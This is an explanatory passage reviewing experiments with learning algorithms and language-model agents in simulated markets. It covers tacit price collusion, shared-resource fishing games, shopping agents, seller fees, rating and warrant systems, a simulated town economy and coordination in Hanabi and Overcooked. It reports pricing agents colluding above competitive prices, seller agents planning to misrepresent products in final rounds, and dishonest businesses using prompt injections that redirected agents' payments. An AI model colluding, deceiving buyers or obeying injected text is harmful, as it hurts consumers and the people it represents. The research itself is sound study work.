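In the simulations, the index fell steadily as Calvano and colleagues lowered δ, from above 0.8 to 0.16 at δ = 0.35. The remaining 0.16 means little, because rounding the competitive price up to the nearest permitted price would produce an index of about 0.12. But the decline began well above the threshold, and the index rose slightly when δ fell below 0.35, contrary to the theory. Calvano and colleagues think this happened because δ also affects how quickly the algorithm replaces old information.

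Other changes mostly moved the result in the expected direction:

| Change from the main experiment | Average profit index |
|---|---|
| None (two firms, δ = 0.95) | 0.85 |
| Three firms | 0.64 |
| Four firms | 0.56 |
| Large random changes in demand | 0.70 |
| One firm enters and leaves the market at random | Below 0.60 |
| No memory of past prices | Slightly above the effect of rounding |

The result without memory is the most useful of these as a check on the method. Algorithms without memory cannot retaliate, so in theory only competitive prices are possible, and the algorithms found them. High prices in the other runs are therefore unlikely to come from a general inability to compete. The results for three and four firms are harder to interpret. Adding a firm makes collusion harder in theory, but it also makes learning harder, because the table grows to about 50,000 cells for three firms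 and more than 750,000 for four. When Calvano and colleagues gave three algorithms more time to experiment, the index rose to nearly 0.75, so some of the fall was a side effect of the learning method.

### The objection from time and settings

At the midpoint of the settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, the algorithms took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years if firms changed prices every five minutes. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, examined how the algorithm works and concluded that there was no immediate reason for alarm. The later journal version argues that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's goals. With a discount factor of 0.95, profit 100 periods ahead is worth 0.6% of the same profit today, so a firm that discounts at this rate has almost no interest in what it will earn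 after 850,000 periods.

In the journal version, den Boer and colleagues also object that both firms in the experiment must use the same algorithm, with the same settings and list of prices, and start it at the same moment. A firm would have reason to choose a different algorithm, because the first alternative pricing rule that the researchers tried outperformed Q-learning. They suggest that matching all these choices would itself require an explicit cartel agreement, which is already illegal.

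Seemingly technical choices in a simulation's design can also change the kind of outcome it produces. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Klein (2021) had Q-learning algorithms set prices in turn instead of simultaneously. When only a few prices were permitted, the algorithms learned collusive equilibria with stable prices. As the number of permitted prices grew, they increasingly settled into cycles in which prices rose and fell but stayed above the competitive level on average.

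Calvano and colleagues anticipated part of the objection about time. Profits in their runs began to rise long before the algorithms settled, and a firm could train its software in a simulation before using it. To test the value of such training, they separated the trained pairs and matched each algorithm with one it had not trained against. The index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, so most of what the algorithms had learned was specific to their original opponents. It then recovered to a somewhat lower level than before, in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Training in advance would shorten the process, but collusion would still have to develop again in the real market, and both firms would need to use compatible software.

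### Language models as price setters

Language models avoid the long training period because they are already trained. Fish and colleagues ran each market for only 300 rounds. In every round, the model received its production cost, a price ceiling, up to 100 rounds of market history and two files it had written in the previous round, one for plans and one for insights. The researchers did not reveal the demand formula or say that the competitor was a computer program. In tests with a single seller, GPT-4 reached the monopoly price in all 12 runs with the files, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased both files after each round.

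The profit index makes these results comparable with the earlier ones. When both GPT-4 agents had the instructions that mentioned undercutting, each firm earned an average of 28.6 per round over the last 50 rounds, an index of about 0.55. With the instructions that stressed long-run profit, total profits were close to the monopoly level. GPT-5.2, with the long-run profit instructions, averaged 27.2, an index of 0.43. Its median profit was higher, at 29.2, so a minority of less profitable runs pulled the average down.

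Besides including the remark about undercutting, one version of the instructions encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and told the agent to commit to a strategy only once it was confident. So the comparison shows that wording matters, but not which phrase was responsible. The remark probably gave the agents no new facts. When Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents given each version whether pricing below a competitor usually sells more, all 20 answers for each version were yes.

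To test whether the written plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues restarted finished runs from an early round, replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and erased its insights. The agent's next price rose by an average of 0.039. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Each change is about 5% of the gap between the production cost and the monopoly price. Erasing the insights cannot explain both results, because the researchers erased them in both cases and prices moved in opposite directions.

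The evidence of retaliation is weaker than for Q-learning. Fish and colleagues used data from completed rounds to estimate how an agent's price followed its rival's previous price. With the long-run profit instructions, a rival's price that was 0.10 lower was associated with the agent setting a price about 0.01 lower in the next round. With the undercutting instructions, the difference was about 0.002. These are correlations, and they are small compared with the 13% price cut that followed a forced deviation in the Q-learning experiment. Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion broadly, as learning algorithms producing prices above the competitive level without anyone having designed them to. Their results clearly meet that definition but are only suggestive about the stricter one, which requires a system of punishments.

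Fish and colleagues also tested the prediction about patience by rewriting the undercutting instructions to say that earlier profit is always better than later profit. In 12 runs, the average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 under the original wording. Human subjects in an earlier laboratory experiment had colluded less when they had reason to discount the future. The language models instead wrote about price wars 1.7 times as often as before, and Fish and colleagues speculate that any mention of the future made the models consider it more.

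The prediction may not have failed, because the instructions didn't say how much less a later profit was worth. An agent that discounted the future only slightly would still have δ well above 0.39, and theory would then allow high prices. An experimenter can set δ exactly in Q-learning but can only describe it in a prompt. A sharper test would state a number, such as a 70% chance that the market closes after each round. For a firm that cares only about expected profit, this has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.3.

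The objection about time does not apply to the language-model results, since 300 daily price changes take less than a year. The objection about identical settings still applies in part. Prices stayed above the competitive level when the two firms' agents had different instructions, and when one firm had a better product. But in the market with mixed instructions, the agent with the undercutting instructions earned more than its rival, so the other firm would have an incentive to switch. If both firms used the undercutting instructions, the index would settle closer to 0.55 than to 1. In a 2025 follow-up study, Fish and colleagues found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models.

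### Sharing a lake

Cooperation between the agents harms outsiders in the pricing game, but in shared-resource games everyone benefits if the agents restrain themselves. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presented the GovSim games. In one of them, five copies of a language model fish in the same lake, which holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, learn what everyone took and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. A run counts as a survival if it lasts 12 months.

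If the lake holds h tons, the agents can together take h / 2 without shrinking the stock, so each can take 10 tons from a full lake. If each takes 12 instead, 40 tons remain and grow to 80. The same catch the next month leaves 20, which grow to 40, and in the third month the agents empty the lake.

Each agent has an incentive to overfish. An agent that takes one extra ton from a full lake gains a ton now, but the lake holds two tons less next month. If the group cuts its catch equally to restore the stock, each agent gives up 0.4 tons. The group gives up two tons in total, but the agent that took the extra ton ends up 0.6 tons better off. As in the pricing game, the prospect of retaliation can change this incentive.

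Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times: five times with the lake, five with a pasture and five with a river that factories pollute. GPT-4o did best, surviving in 53% of its runs. Claude 3 Opus survived in 47% and GPT-4 in 7%, and most of the smaller models used up the resource in the first month. When Piatti and colleagues added a selfish newcomer to a group of four GPT-4o agents after three months, survival fell to 33%. Communication reduced overuse by 21%.

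These failures don't necessarily confirm the theory that selfish incentives destroy shared resources, because the models may not have understood how their catches would affect the resource. Piatti and colleagues tested this with a prompt based on "universalization", the moral habit of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. They told each agent that the resource would shrink the next month if everyone took more than a stated amount, according to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025). The groups lasted significantly longer even though the payoffs had not changed, so poor foresight was part of the problem. However, the agents no longer had to calculate the amount themselves, so the improvement is weak evidence that moral reasoning helped.

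Newer models do better when fish are plentiful. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) ran eight models from the Claude, GPT, Qwen and Mistral families in a stricter version of the lake. Each agent needs 7 units of fish per round and permanently leaves the game if its catch and savings fall short. Rehm also reduced the lake's capacity over time in two of the three scenarios. The table gives results from 40 runs per scenario in which the agents could talk but not make binding laws.

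| Final capacity of the lake | Sustainable catch per round | Needed by five agents | Lasted 12 rounds | Lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 35 | 72.5% | 52.5% |
| 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 20% | 5% |
| 56 | 28 | 35 | 20% | 0% |

The 72.5% is not directly comparable with the 53% from 2024. Rehm used only the fishing story, which had been the easiest of the original three, added a minimum catch, and averaged over several models, some of them small. Comparing the rows is more reliable, because only the lake's capacity changes. In the middle scenario, all five agents could have survived by saving fish while the lake was full, but they did so in only 2 of 40 runs. In the last scenario, fishing alone could support only four agents, so the group had to draw on savings, lose a member or collapse.

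In other runs, Rehm let the agents write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. With a plentiful lake, the share of runs in which nobody starved rose from 52.5% to 75%, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. In the harshest scenario, the share was 2.5%. Agents often proposed laws to remove a member but rarely passed them. When Rehm let the models reason at length before answering, the share rose to 27.5%, and all of those successful groups had reduced their membership.

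### When the agents have read the theory

When language models behave as a theory predicts, they may be recalling their training data, which almost certainly included many accounts of price wars, overfishing and other standard games. A Q-learning algorithm has no such material to recall, since it starts with only a table of numbers. In the theory, the outcome arises from incentives, because each agent compares its options and finds that it would gain nothing by switching. A model that repeats a familiar answer can produce the same outcome for a different reason, and it may keep giving that answer after the incentives have changed.

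Experimenters can make recall less useful by disguising the game. Fish and colleagues never named the pricing game, withheld the demand formula and multiplied the currency by 1, 3.2 or 10, so an agent could not recall the right price. It could still remember a general strategy, such as avoiding price wars. The researchers think it plausible that published antitrust cases and research papers, including their own, influence how models set prices. They could not check this, because nobody can yet reliably trace a model's behaviour to particular training documents.

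They also tried an auction in which two agents bid for an item that both value equally. The winner pays its own bid, and the textbook equilibrium is for both to bid the full value, which leaves no profit. Agents whose instructions mentioned that higher bids win more often bid nearly the full value and earned 0.6% of it on average. Agents whose instructions mentioned that lower bids cost less earned 11.5%. The auction was the same in both cases, so the agents were not simply reciting its equilibrium. But the wording may have reminded them of different lessons, so the experiment doesn't rule out recall.

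GovSim comes close to directly testing whether the story around a game changes how models play it, because its lake, pasture and river scenarios share the same mathematics. The models did better with the lake than with the other two, whereas results would have been about equal if only payoffs mattered. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the lake is easier to reason about because it involves only fish, while the pasture involves both sheep and grass. Familiarity could also affect the results, though the direction isn't obvious. The pasture is the setting of Garrett Hardin's well-known essay on the "tragedy of the commons", and a model that draws on the essay might avoid the tragedy or reproduce it.

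The results of Rehm's voting experiment depart further from textbook theory. He took a law from one of the runs and asked agents to vote on versions of it that differed in when they would remove an agent. The law passed 8% of the time when a preview named the agent it would remove at once, and 55% when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. Showing the voters the full program did not close the gap. In a related test with a different removal law, adding one sentence to the prompt could raise agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. Standard game theory does not predict such effects, because a sentence that changes neither the options nor the payoffs should not change the choice.

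A stronger test for recall would keep the familiar story but make its usual lesson wrong. For example, the lake's fish stock could recover fully every month, however many fish the agents caught. Restraint would then have no benefit, so an agent that still argued for small catches would be following the story rather than the incentives it faced. Repeating the test with invented names for the lake and the fish would show whether the story had caused the mistake.

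Recall is a serious problem if the experiment is meant to show whether incentives alone produce collusion. It matters less if the aim is to predict what prices a particular model will set, because the model will have the same training when it sets prices in a real shop. Even then, its behaviour may change if the shop's situation doesn't resemble the textbook case.

### From the simulated market to a real one

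The pricing experiments show that sellers can hold prices above the competitive level without communicating or being instructed to collude. Experiments with changed parameters also identify conditions for collusion. For example, Q-learning algorithms need memory and patience.

These conclusions apply to a market whose rules the experimenters chose. In the basic version, costs never change, no new competitor arrives, and each firm sees its rival's price immediately. Calvano and colleagues relaxed several such assumptions, but only one at a time, while a real market may break all of them at once. They also identify an important case they had not tested, in which a firm's costs can fall without its rival knowing. The rival then cannot tell whether a lower price is an attempt to steal customers or a response to lower costs. It would start needless price wars if it retaliated against every cut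 and invite undercutting if it ignored them, so collusion might be much harder to maintain.

Finding out how often real firms face this uncertainty takes data from actual markets, such as the prices at German petrol stations, rather than more rounds of the same simulation. Calvano and colleagues suggest that simulation could then help investigate particular firms. A competition authority that suspected them could demand their pricing software and run it in a close copy of their industry, which it could never do with human managers.

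## Simulated markets and economies of language-model agents

Researchers could work out theoretical predictions for the pricing and fishing games before running them. They rarely can for a market in which hundreds of agents search, exchange messages and decide whom to pay, so they compare its results with other baselines, such as what fully informed buyers would have achieved or what happens in the same market with one rule changed.

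Bansal and colleagues used fully informed buyers as the benchmark in Magentic Marketplace, the Microsoft platform described earlier. The customers and businesses are invented, and the businesses are either Mexican restaurants or home-improvement contractors. The researchers used a market of 100 customers and 300 businesses and a smaller one of 33 customers and 99 businesses.

### What a good purchase is worth

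A customer's utility is the score from the fish-taco example, which is the value of the purchase minus the price paid. The value is twice the average price of the requested items if the purchase meets every requirement, and zero if it doesn't.

Another of the invented customers wants a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The dish costs about $11, so a purchase that meets the request is worth $22. Suppose four restaurants serve it (these four are invented):

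| Restaurant | Price | Outdoor seating | Live music | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $9 | No | Yes | 0 − 9 = −9 |
| B | $10 | Yes | Yes | 22 − 10 = 12 |
| C | $12 | Yes | Yes | 22 − 12 = 10 |
| D | $11 | Yes | No | 0 − 11 = −11 |

Bansal and colleagues calculated the welfare that four baseline buyers would achieve. All four know which restaurants serve the dish, but they differ in what else they know:

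| Baseline buyer | Also knows | Chooses | Average utility here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random by menu | Nothing else | Any of the four | 0.50 |
| Cheapest by menu | Prices | A | −9 |
| Random by menu and amenities | Amenities | B or C | 11 |
| Optimal | Prices and amenities | B | 12 |

The two random buyers differ only in whether they know the amenities, so the gap between them shows how much an agent could gain by asking about amenities. The gap between the optimal buyer and the random buyer who knows the amenities shows how much comparing prices adds. In this example, asking about amenities is worth $10.50 and comparing prices is worth $1, so an agent that ignored prices could still come close to the optimum. The welfare score mostly reflects whether agents confirm the requirements, because buying a meal at a place that doesn't meet them forfeits the whole $22.

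With perfect search, each customer's agent received the three best-matching businesses. With ordinary search, it wrote its own queries and got pages of ten results, matched on menu items. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the optimum with perfect search. The commercial models did less well with ordinary search, but still beat the random buyer that knew only menus and the buyer that chose by price. Those baseline buyers had an advantage, because they started with a complete list of restaurants that serve the dish, while the agents had to find those restaurants themselves. In Microsoft's announcement, however, Bansal and colleagues describe GPT-5 as near-optimal even with ordinary search.

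Some open models struggled with the task itself. Qwen3-14b sometimes stopped before paying, and at other times it bought repeatedly without any visible criteria.

### More search results, worse purchases

Longer lists of search results reduced welfare in the larger restaurant market, even though an agent can read a hundred results in the time a person reads three. When the number of results rose from 3 to 100, welfare fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The GPT-5 runs used minimal reasoning, so that figure may overstate the problem for the model as people normally use it.

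The announcement by Bansal and colleagues gives rounded figures for five models, in a market where the optimum was about 2,200:

| Model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results | Messages per customer with 100 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 | 5–10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 | 5–10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 | Over 110 |
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1,100 | About 40 |
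| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 | 10–15 |

(For GPT-5 with 100 results, the text of the announcement gives 1,400, but its chart shows about 1,100, which agrees with the 44% in the paper.)

Bansal and colleagues suggest that an agent with a long list contacts more unsuitable businesses, so it has more of their replies to read and the earliest offers are more likely to be poor. This explanation fits Gemini, which wrote to every business on the list, better than Sonnet 4, which sent few messages however long the list was. Sonnet 4 had trouble choosing whom to contact and often wrote to restaurants that didn't sell what the customer wanted.

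The market's design probably contributed too. The researchers generated candidate businesses around each customer's order, and both market sizes have three businesses per customer, so most of the other 97 results on a list of 100 were likely irrelevant. Bansal and colleagues call the effect a "paradox of choice", but their agents received more irrelevant results rather than more good options. In a city with forty decent taquerias, the twentieth result might be as useful as the second.

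### The first offer usually wins

Customers' agents chose the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the market. In the restaurant market, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it 93% of the time and GPT-4o always did. GPT-4.1 was the least affected, but it still chose the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third only 13%. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gives a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, and they warn that businesses would benefit more from investing in faster replies than in better food.

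The direction of this result is solid, but its size is less certain. The published percentages for proposals are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each may be based on as few as 15 purchases. If so, choosing the first proposal all 15 times would be very unlikely to happen by chance, but a ratio of 10 or 30 to 1 depends on whether the third proposal was chosen once or never.

The pattern appeared in every model that managed to buy, so Bansal and colleagues suspect a limitation in how language models handle decisions that unfold over time. But every model also used the same protocol, which could explain the pattern equally well. In Magentic Marketplace, offers arrive one at a time, an agent can pay as soon as it has one, and none of the five available actions collects the offers for comparison.

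The effect of this bias also depends on whether the competing offers differed, since taking the first offer harms the customer only when a better one is on its way. Bansal and colleagues used three identical businesses in a separate test of list order, but they don't say whether the businesses in the proposal test were identical. If they were, the customer lost nothing by taking the first offer.

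Showing all the options at once helps separate the effect of order from that of timing. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), AI shoppers chose the first-presented option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, a much weaker preference. Being first was worth at most 3.2% of the price for models that responded to price, but more than 80% for two models that largely ignored it. In the list-order test by Bansal and colleagues, the leading models chose all three positions about equally often, while the small Qwen3-4B picked the last-listed contractor two-thirds of the time.

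These comparisons suggest that much of the first-proposal effect comes from offers arriving one after another, though the models may also contribute. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found that the opening price in a negotiation still pulled the final price towards it in the most capable models available at the time. A direct test would hold back all proposals until a deadline and then deliver them together in random order. If agents stopped favouring the quickest business, the market's designers could fix the problem without waiting for better models.

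*PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, counts a model's choices as evidence of its preferences only after establishing that the order of options doesn't drive those choices. The same precaution suits any study of this kind.

### Businesses that exaggerate or cheat

Bansal and colleagues also let one business put dishonest text in its description. The text contained false awards, invented reviews, warnings of food poisoning at competitors, or prompt injections, which are planted text that a model may obey as instructions. Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted the manipulation, although a strong injection sometimes worked on Gemini. With GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B, injections often redirected every payment to the dishonest business. False awards and reviews also won it extra payments from GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B.

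Here the protocol stayed the same while the results varied widely, so most of the variation must come from the models. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found large differences between models even without a market. In its experiment, three models chose which of two products with identical specifications to recommend, one from a real brand and one from a fictional brand with added marketing copy. Claims of authority or popularity overcame the real brand's advantage in 50% to 73% of cases, while overt sales pressure did so in about 10% to 13%. As claims of authority grew stronger, their success rate on the GPT model rose from 15% to 92.5%, but on Claude the strongest claims worked less well than moderate ones.

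The platform's rules still determine how much damage an easily deceived model can do. Magentic Marketplace passes on descriptions without checking them, but a real marketplace could verify a claimed award before displaying it.

These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and apparently no one has published a rerun with 2026 models. The percentages may therefore be out of date, particularly for manipulation, where the results depended heavily on the model. But a bias caused by the protocol could persist through several generations of models.

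### When sellers can respond

*Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulates a car-rental market in which sellers, unlike the restaurants in Magentic Marketplace, can change their prices when customers start using better agents. Six sellers, each run by a language model, charge about $70 a day for a rental that costs them $80, and they make up the difference with two fees. One, of up to $15, applies if the renter returns the car without refuelling it, which an assistant can't do for them. The other, of up to $12, pays for an extra that the contract selects in advance and that the renter or their assistant can cancel online.

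To create a control, Huang and Xiao ran each market for eight periods without assistants, saved its state, and continued it for 24 more periods in several versions. The versions differed in whether half of the 200 renters received an assistant and whether sellers could change their terms. All versions used the same renters, daily schedules and random draws. Because runs with language models can diverge even under identical conditions, they also compared pairs of unchanged runs to measure the noise. In a single market, this noise was about $2.60 a day for the spending of renters who never had an assistant, so Huang and Xiao ran 30 markets to detect smaller effects.

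Assistants that could cancel the extra themselves saved their users $13.70 a day when sellers' terms were frozen, but only $8.70 when sellers could adapt. Sellers who could adapt raised the daily rate by $4.40 and lowered their fees. Of the $8.70, $3.70 had nothing to do with fees. Without an assistant, these renters ended about 15% of days without a car, usually because they never finished a booking, and paid $120 for taxis. The assistants almost eliminated such days. This benefit depends on how often simulated renters fail to book, and Huang and Xiao caution that real people may fail less or more often.

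Economic theory suggests that renters without an assistant should end up worse off. If half the customers avoid a fee, sellers raise the base price for everyone, and the remaining customers pay both the fee and the higher price. Huang and Xiao measured how the simulated renters and assistants behaved and built those rates into a simple rule-based market, which predicted that unassisted renters would pay $3.60 more a day. In the language-model markets, they paid $0.38 more, with a 95% confidence interval from −$0.60 to +$1.30. The forecast correctly predicted that sellers would raise the daily rate, but the predicted rise of $9.60 was more than twice the actual one.

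The first ten markets alone would have supported a different conclusion, because unassisted renters in them paid $1.71 more, with an interval that just excluded zero. In the next 20, the difference averaged −$0.28. Huang and Xiao had committed to pooling the results before they ran the extra markets, so they could not choose the more interesting result afterwards.

When Huang and Xiao changed only the model used for the sellers, the share of cases in which a seller charged no fees rose from 19% to 87%. With the new model, unassisted renters spent about $2.70 a day less once assistants entered the market, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no change or an increase.

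The renters were also unusual in reading the small print on 82.5% of days, whereas field studies have found that between 0.1% and 1% of shoppers open a software licence. Their reading rate failed a check that Huang and Xiao had set in advance, so they limit their conclusions to customers who read the terms but fail to act on them. An assistant that simply told its user about a fee might be worth much more to someone who never reads the terms.

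### Ratings and guarantees

Unlike Magentic Marketplace, where agents cannot leave reviews, *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with ratings, in which GPT-4o agents remember past rounds. Sellers know whether a product is of high or low quality, but buyers find out only after paying. The platform fixes the prices, so a seller earns $4 on an honest high-quality sale and $1 on an honest low-quality sale. Passing off a low-quality product as high-quality earns the seller $6 and loses the buyer $4.

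In the control market, buyers could only rate sellers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In the other market, sellers could also attach a warrant, a deposit that they forfeit if a buyer successfully challenges the claim. The deposit for a high-quality claim is $8 and a challenge costs $1. A seller caught cheating loses $2 (6 − 8), and the buyer gains $3 (−4 + 8 − 1). If buyers challenge a false claim with probability p, cheating earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, which is less than the $4 from selling honestly once p exceeds one-quarter.

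Averages over five runs of each market moved as this calculation suggests:

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 357 | 462 |
| Sales of misrepresented products | 46 | 14 |
| Total seller profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Total buyer utility | 776 | 1,485 |

Ratings failed partly because a seller near the end of the game has no future sales to protect. When Lei and colleagues asked sellers about their plans, all of the sellers said they intended to exploit the final rounds. Such questions may suggest the idea to an agent, so the actual sales are better evidence than the stated intentions.

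In a further experiment, Lei and colleagues opened a channel between sellers and used it to send messages about financial trouble, expecting more cheating. Instead, with ratings alone, misrepresented sales fell to between 7 and 10 per run, from 46 in the market without messages. The channel and the financial pressure were introduced together, so it's hard to tell which of them reduced cheating. Warrants still reduced it further when the messages concerned platform fees or debt. Under a simulated price war, however, misrepresented sales averaged 8.0 with warrants and 9.8 without, a difference well within the variation between runs. The benefit of warrants therefore depends on other features of the market.

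### A town with more tourists but the same wages

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) tracks where money goes after a customer pays, the point at which market simulations usually stop. The simulation places 100 agents in a model of Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal, with 762 businesses and other places and 3,981 priced menu items. Agents work shifts, buy food and talk, and some own businesses and may set prices and wages. The software tracks every rupee. Most runs lasted two simulated weeks and used the model Qwen3.8-27B.

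The main comparison is between separate runs with different numbers of tourists. In the quiet runs, 0.5 tourists arrived per hour, and in the busy runs 6, or 12 times as many. Regmi and colleagues call this a demand shock, though arrivals stayed at one level throughout each run. A different set of runs included a temporary surge. The averages, in Nepalese rupees, come from eight or nine runs at each level:

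| | Quiet | Busy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses with any sales | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per active business | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages paid | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Share of menu items repriced | 0.27% | 0.32% | – |

More businesses made sales, and each sold more, but the small differences in wages and repricing could have been due to chance. Wages as a share of revenue fell from 90% to 20%.

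The rise in revenue is less informative than it looks because almost all of it was tourists' money, and the experimenters controlled how much of that came in. Tourists spent about 88,000 rupees in the quiet runs and 1,134,000 in the busy ones. The remaining revenue was about 202,000 rupees in the quiet runs and 203,000 in the busy ones, so the boom led to almost no extra spending by residents.

Regmi and colleagues also gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents. Thirteen days later, the recipients still held 96.7% of the money. Human households typically spend between a fifth and a half of a windfall, though the agents had less than two weeks to spend theirs.

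Longer runs changed one of the conclusions. After two weeks, the agents' ranking by wealth was almost the same as at the start, with a rank correlation of 0.964 (1 means an identical order). The correlation fell to 0.832 after 12 weeks and 0.752 after 26, so the distribution of wealth was changing slowly, though it would have seemed fixed in a two-week study. The exact speed of the change is less certain than the trend because there were only four 12-week runs and one 26-week run.

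It's uncertain whether the agents or the town's design kept wages and prices still. Owners tried to change a price only about 18 times per run, out of some 28,000 actions by all agents. Regmi and colleagues say the menus were also designed to be hard to change, and they haven't separated the two causes. They propose reminding owners that they can raise wages when business is good. If wages then rose with revenue, the original result would reflect what the prompt brought to the agents' attention rather than a general feature of economies run by language models.

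Other results from the town show how easily the effects of the platform can be mistaken for those of the model. Invitations to talk failed about 97% of the time, mostly because the software limited the number of conversations an agent could join. Replacing Qwen with the smaller gpt-oss-20b lowered median wealth by 23%, but failed economic actions also more than doubled, and the researchers had to fix several technical faults before that model ran properly. Some of the drop in wealth may therefore be due to software problems rather than different economic choices.

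Regmi and colleagues had planned 30 runs per condition, with 15 as a fallback, but completed nine after switching to their own servers and doubling the length of each run. They also studied only one town. Their data are public, so others can check the accounts, but the simulator is not public, which makes it harder to try the reminder to owners.

### Past dealings and real preferences

Customers in Magentic Marketplace do not learn from bad meals. Bansal and colleagues note that real agents and users would learn from repeated dealings. Such learning could weaken the advantage of businesses that reply quickly, if customers stopped returning to those that disappointed them, or strengthen it, if early sales made those businesses the familiar choice.

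*Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) shows how strong the second tendency can be. Ten simulated users put 500 factual questions to six AI systems and gradually came to favour those that had answered them correctly. DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 had almost identical scores on the same questions in an ordinary test, 27.6 and 27.7, but DeepSeek received 21% of the questions in the simulation and Llama 14%. In another simulation, Qwen3 received 52%, compared with the 33% it would have received in proportion to its score. Small early differences can grow when users return to what has worked, and a simulation whose users had no memory would not show this.

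However, giving agents a memory may not be enough to make them learn. When Regmi and colleagues removed the memory tools from their town, they detected no change in any economic outcome. They had only six matched pairs of runs, so they could have missed a modest effect.

These simulations also reduce what people want to a few numbers. The simulated customer who ordered flautas values the meal at exactly $22 with live music and at nothing without it. A real customer might give up the music to save $5, forget to mention an allergy, or find the music too loud. An agent can get a perfect score by meeting the written request and still disappoint the person it represents. To measure satisfaction, researchers need people who receive the meal and can say whether they would order it again.

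## Tests with unfamiliar partners and varied scenarios

The GPT-4 agents in the pricing experiment and the fishing agents in GovSim mostly dealt with copies of themselves. In open use, an agent will also meet agents that other people have built, and good results with copies are weak evidence of how it will perform with these unfamiliar partners. Researchers test agents more broadly by changing the partners, the setting or both, though they can run only a small fraction of the possible combinations.

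### Private conventions

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They can give each other only a limited number of hints about colours and numbers, so good players make each hint carry extra meaning. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) describes Hanabi agents that trained together and learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to signal that the partner's newest card was playable. No human partner would immediately understand this. Nothing in the rules favours red or yellow, so another pair of agents could use blue instead and play just as well together, but fail when matched with agents from the first pair.

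An agent's self-play score is its average result with copies of itself, and its cross-play score is its average result with agents that trained separately. (Self-play is also the name of a training method in which an agent practises with copies of itself.) If J(i, j) is the average score when agents i and j play together, then for N separately trained agents:

- Average self-play score = sum of J(i, i) over all agents / N
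- Average cross-play score = sum of J(i, j) over all pairs with i ≠ j / (N × (N − 1))

Suppose each agent settles at random on one of Hanabi's five colours to mean "play your newest card". In this invented example, two agents score 20 out of 25 if they share a convention and 5 if they don't. Each agent scores 20 in self-play because its partner is a copy of itself. Separately trained agents agree on the colour one time in five, so the cross-play score averages 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5, or 8, a drop that self-play tests alone would not reveal.

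Competitive games can hide this weakness because an opponent's mistakes help the agent. Carroll and colleagues compare a small competitive game with a small cooperative one. In the competitive game, the agent expects 3 points against a perfect opponent and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it chooses a path worth 8 points if its human partner also plays perfectly. When the partner doesn't, both get 1, the worst possible result.

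### Cooking with people

Carroll and colleagues then measured the problem in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn 20 points for each onion soup they serve. The researchers compared three kinds of agent in five kitchens. The first trained with copies of itself, and the second trained with a changing population of other agents. The third finished its training with a simulated human built from recordings of people playing together.

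The researchers first paired the agents with another simulated human, built from separate recordings. The agents trained without human data had done very well when paired with copies of themselves, but they did far worse with this partner. Some of the drop was inevitable because the simulated human played imperfectly, but an agent that had trained with this exact partner scored much higher, so most of the drop came from poor coordination.

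In the second test, 60 people each played with one kind of agent. The agent that had trained with a simulated human did better than the other two in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in the simulation, and Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people learned to work around their partners' habits. In one ring-shaped kitchen, the agents trained without human data usually acted as if everyone would circulate in one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The simulated human could not learn to give way, so testing with a simulated partner that never adapts may exaggerate how much an agent's private conventions hurt its performance with people.

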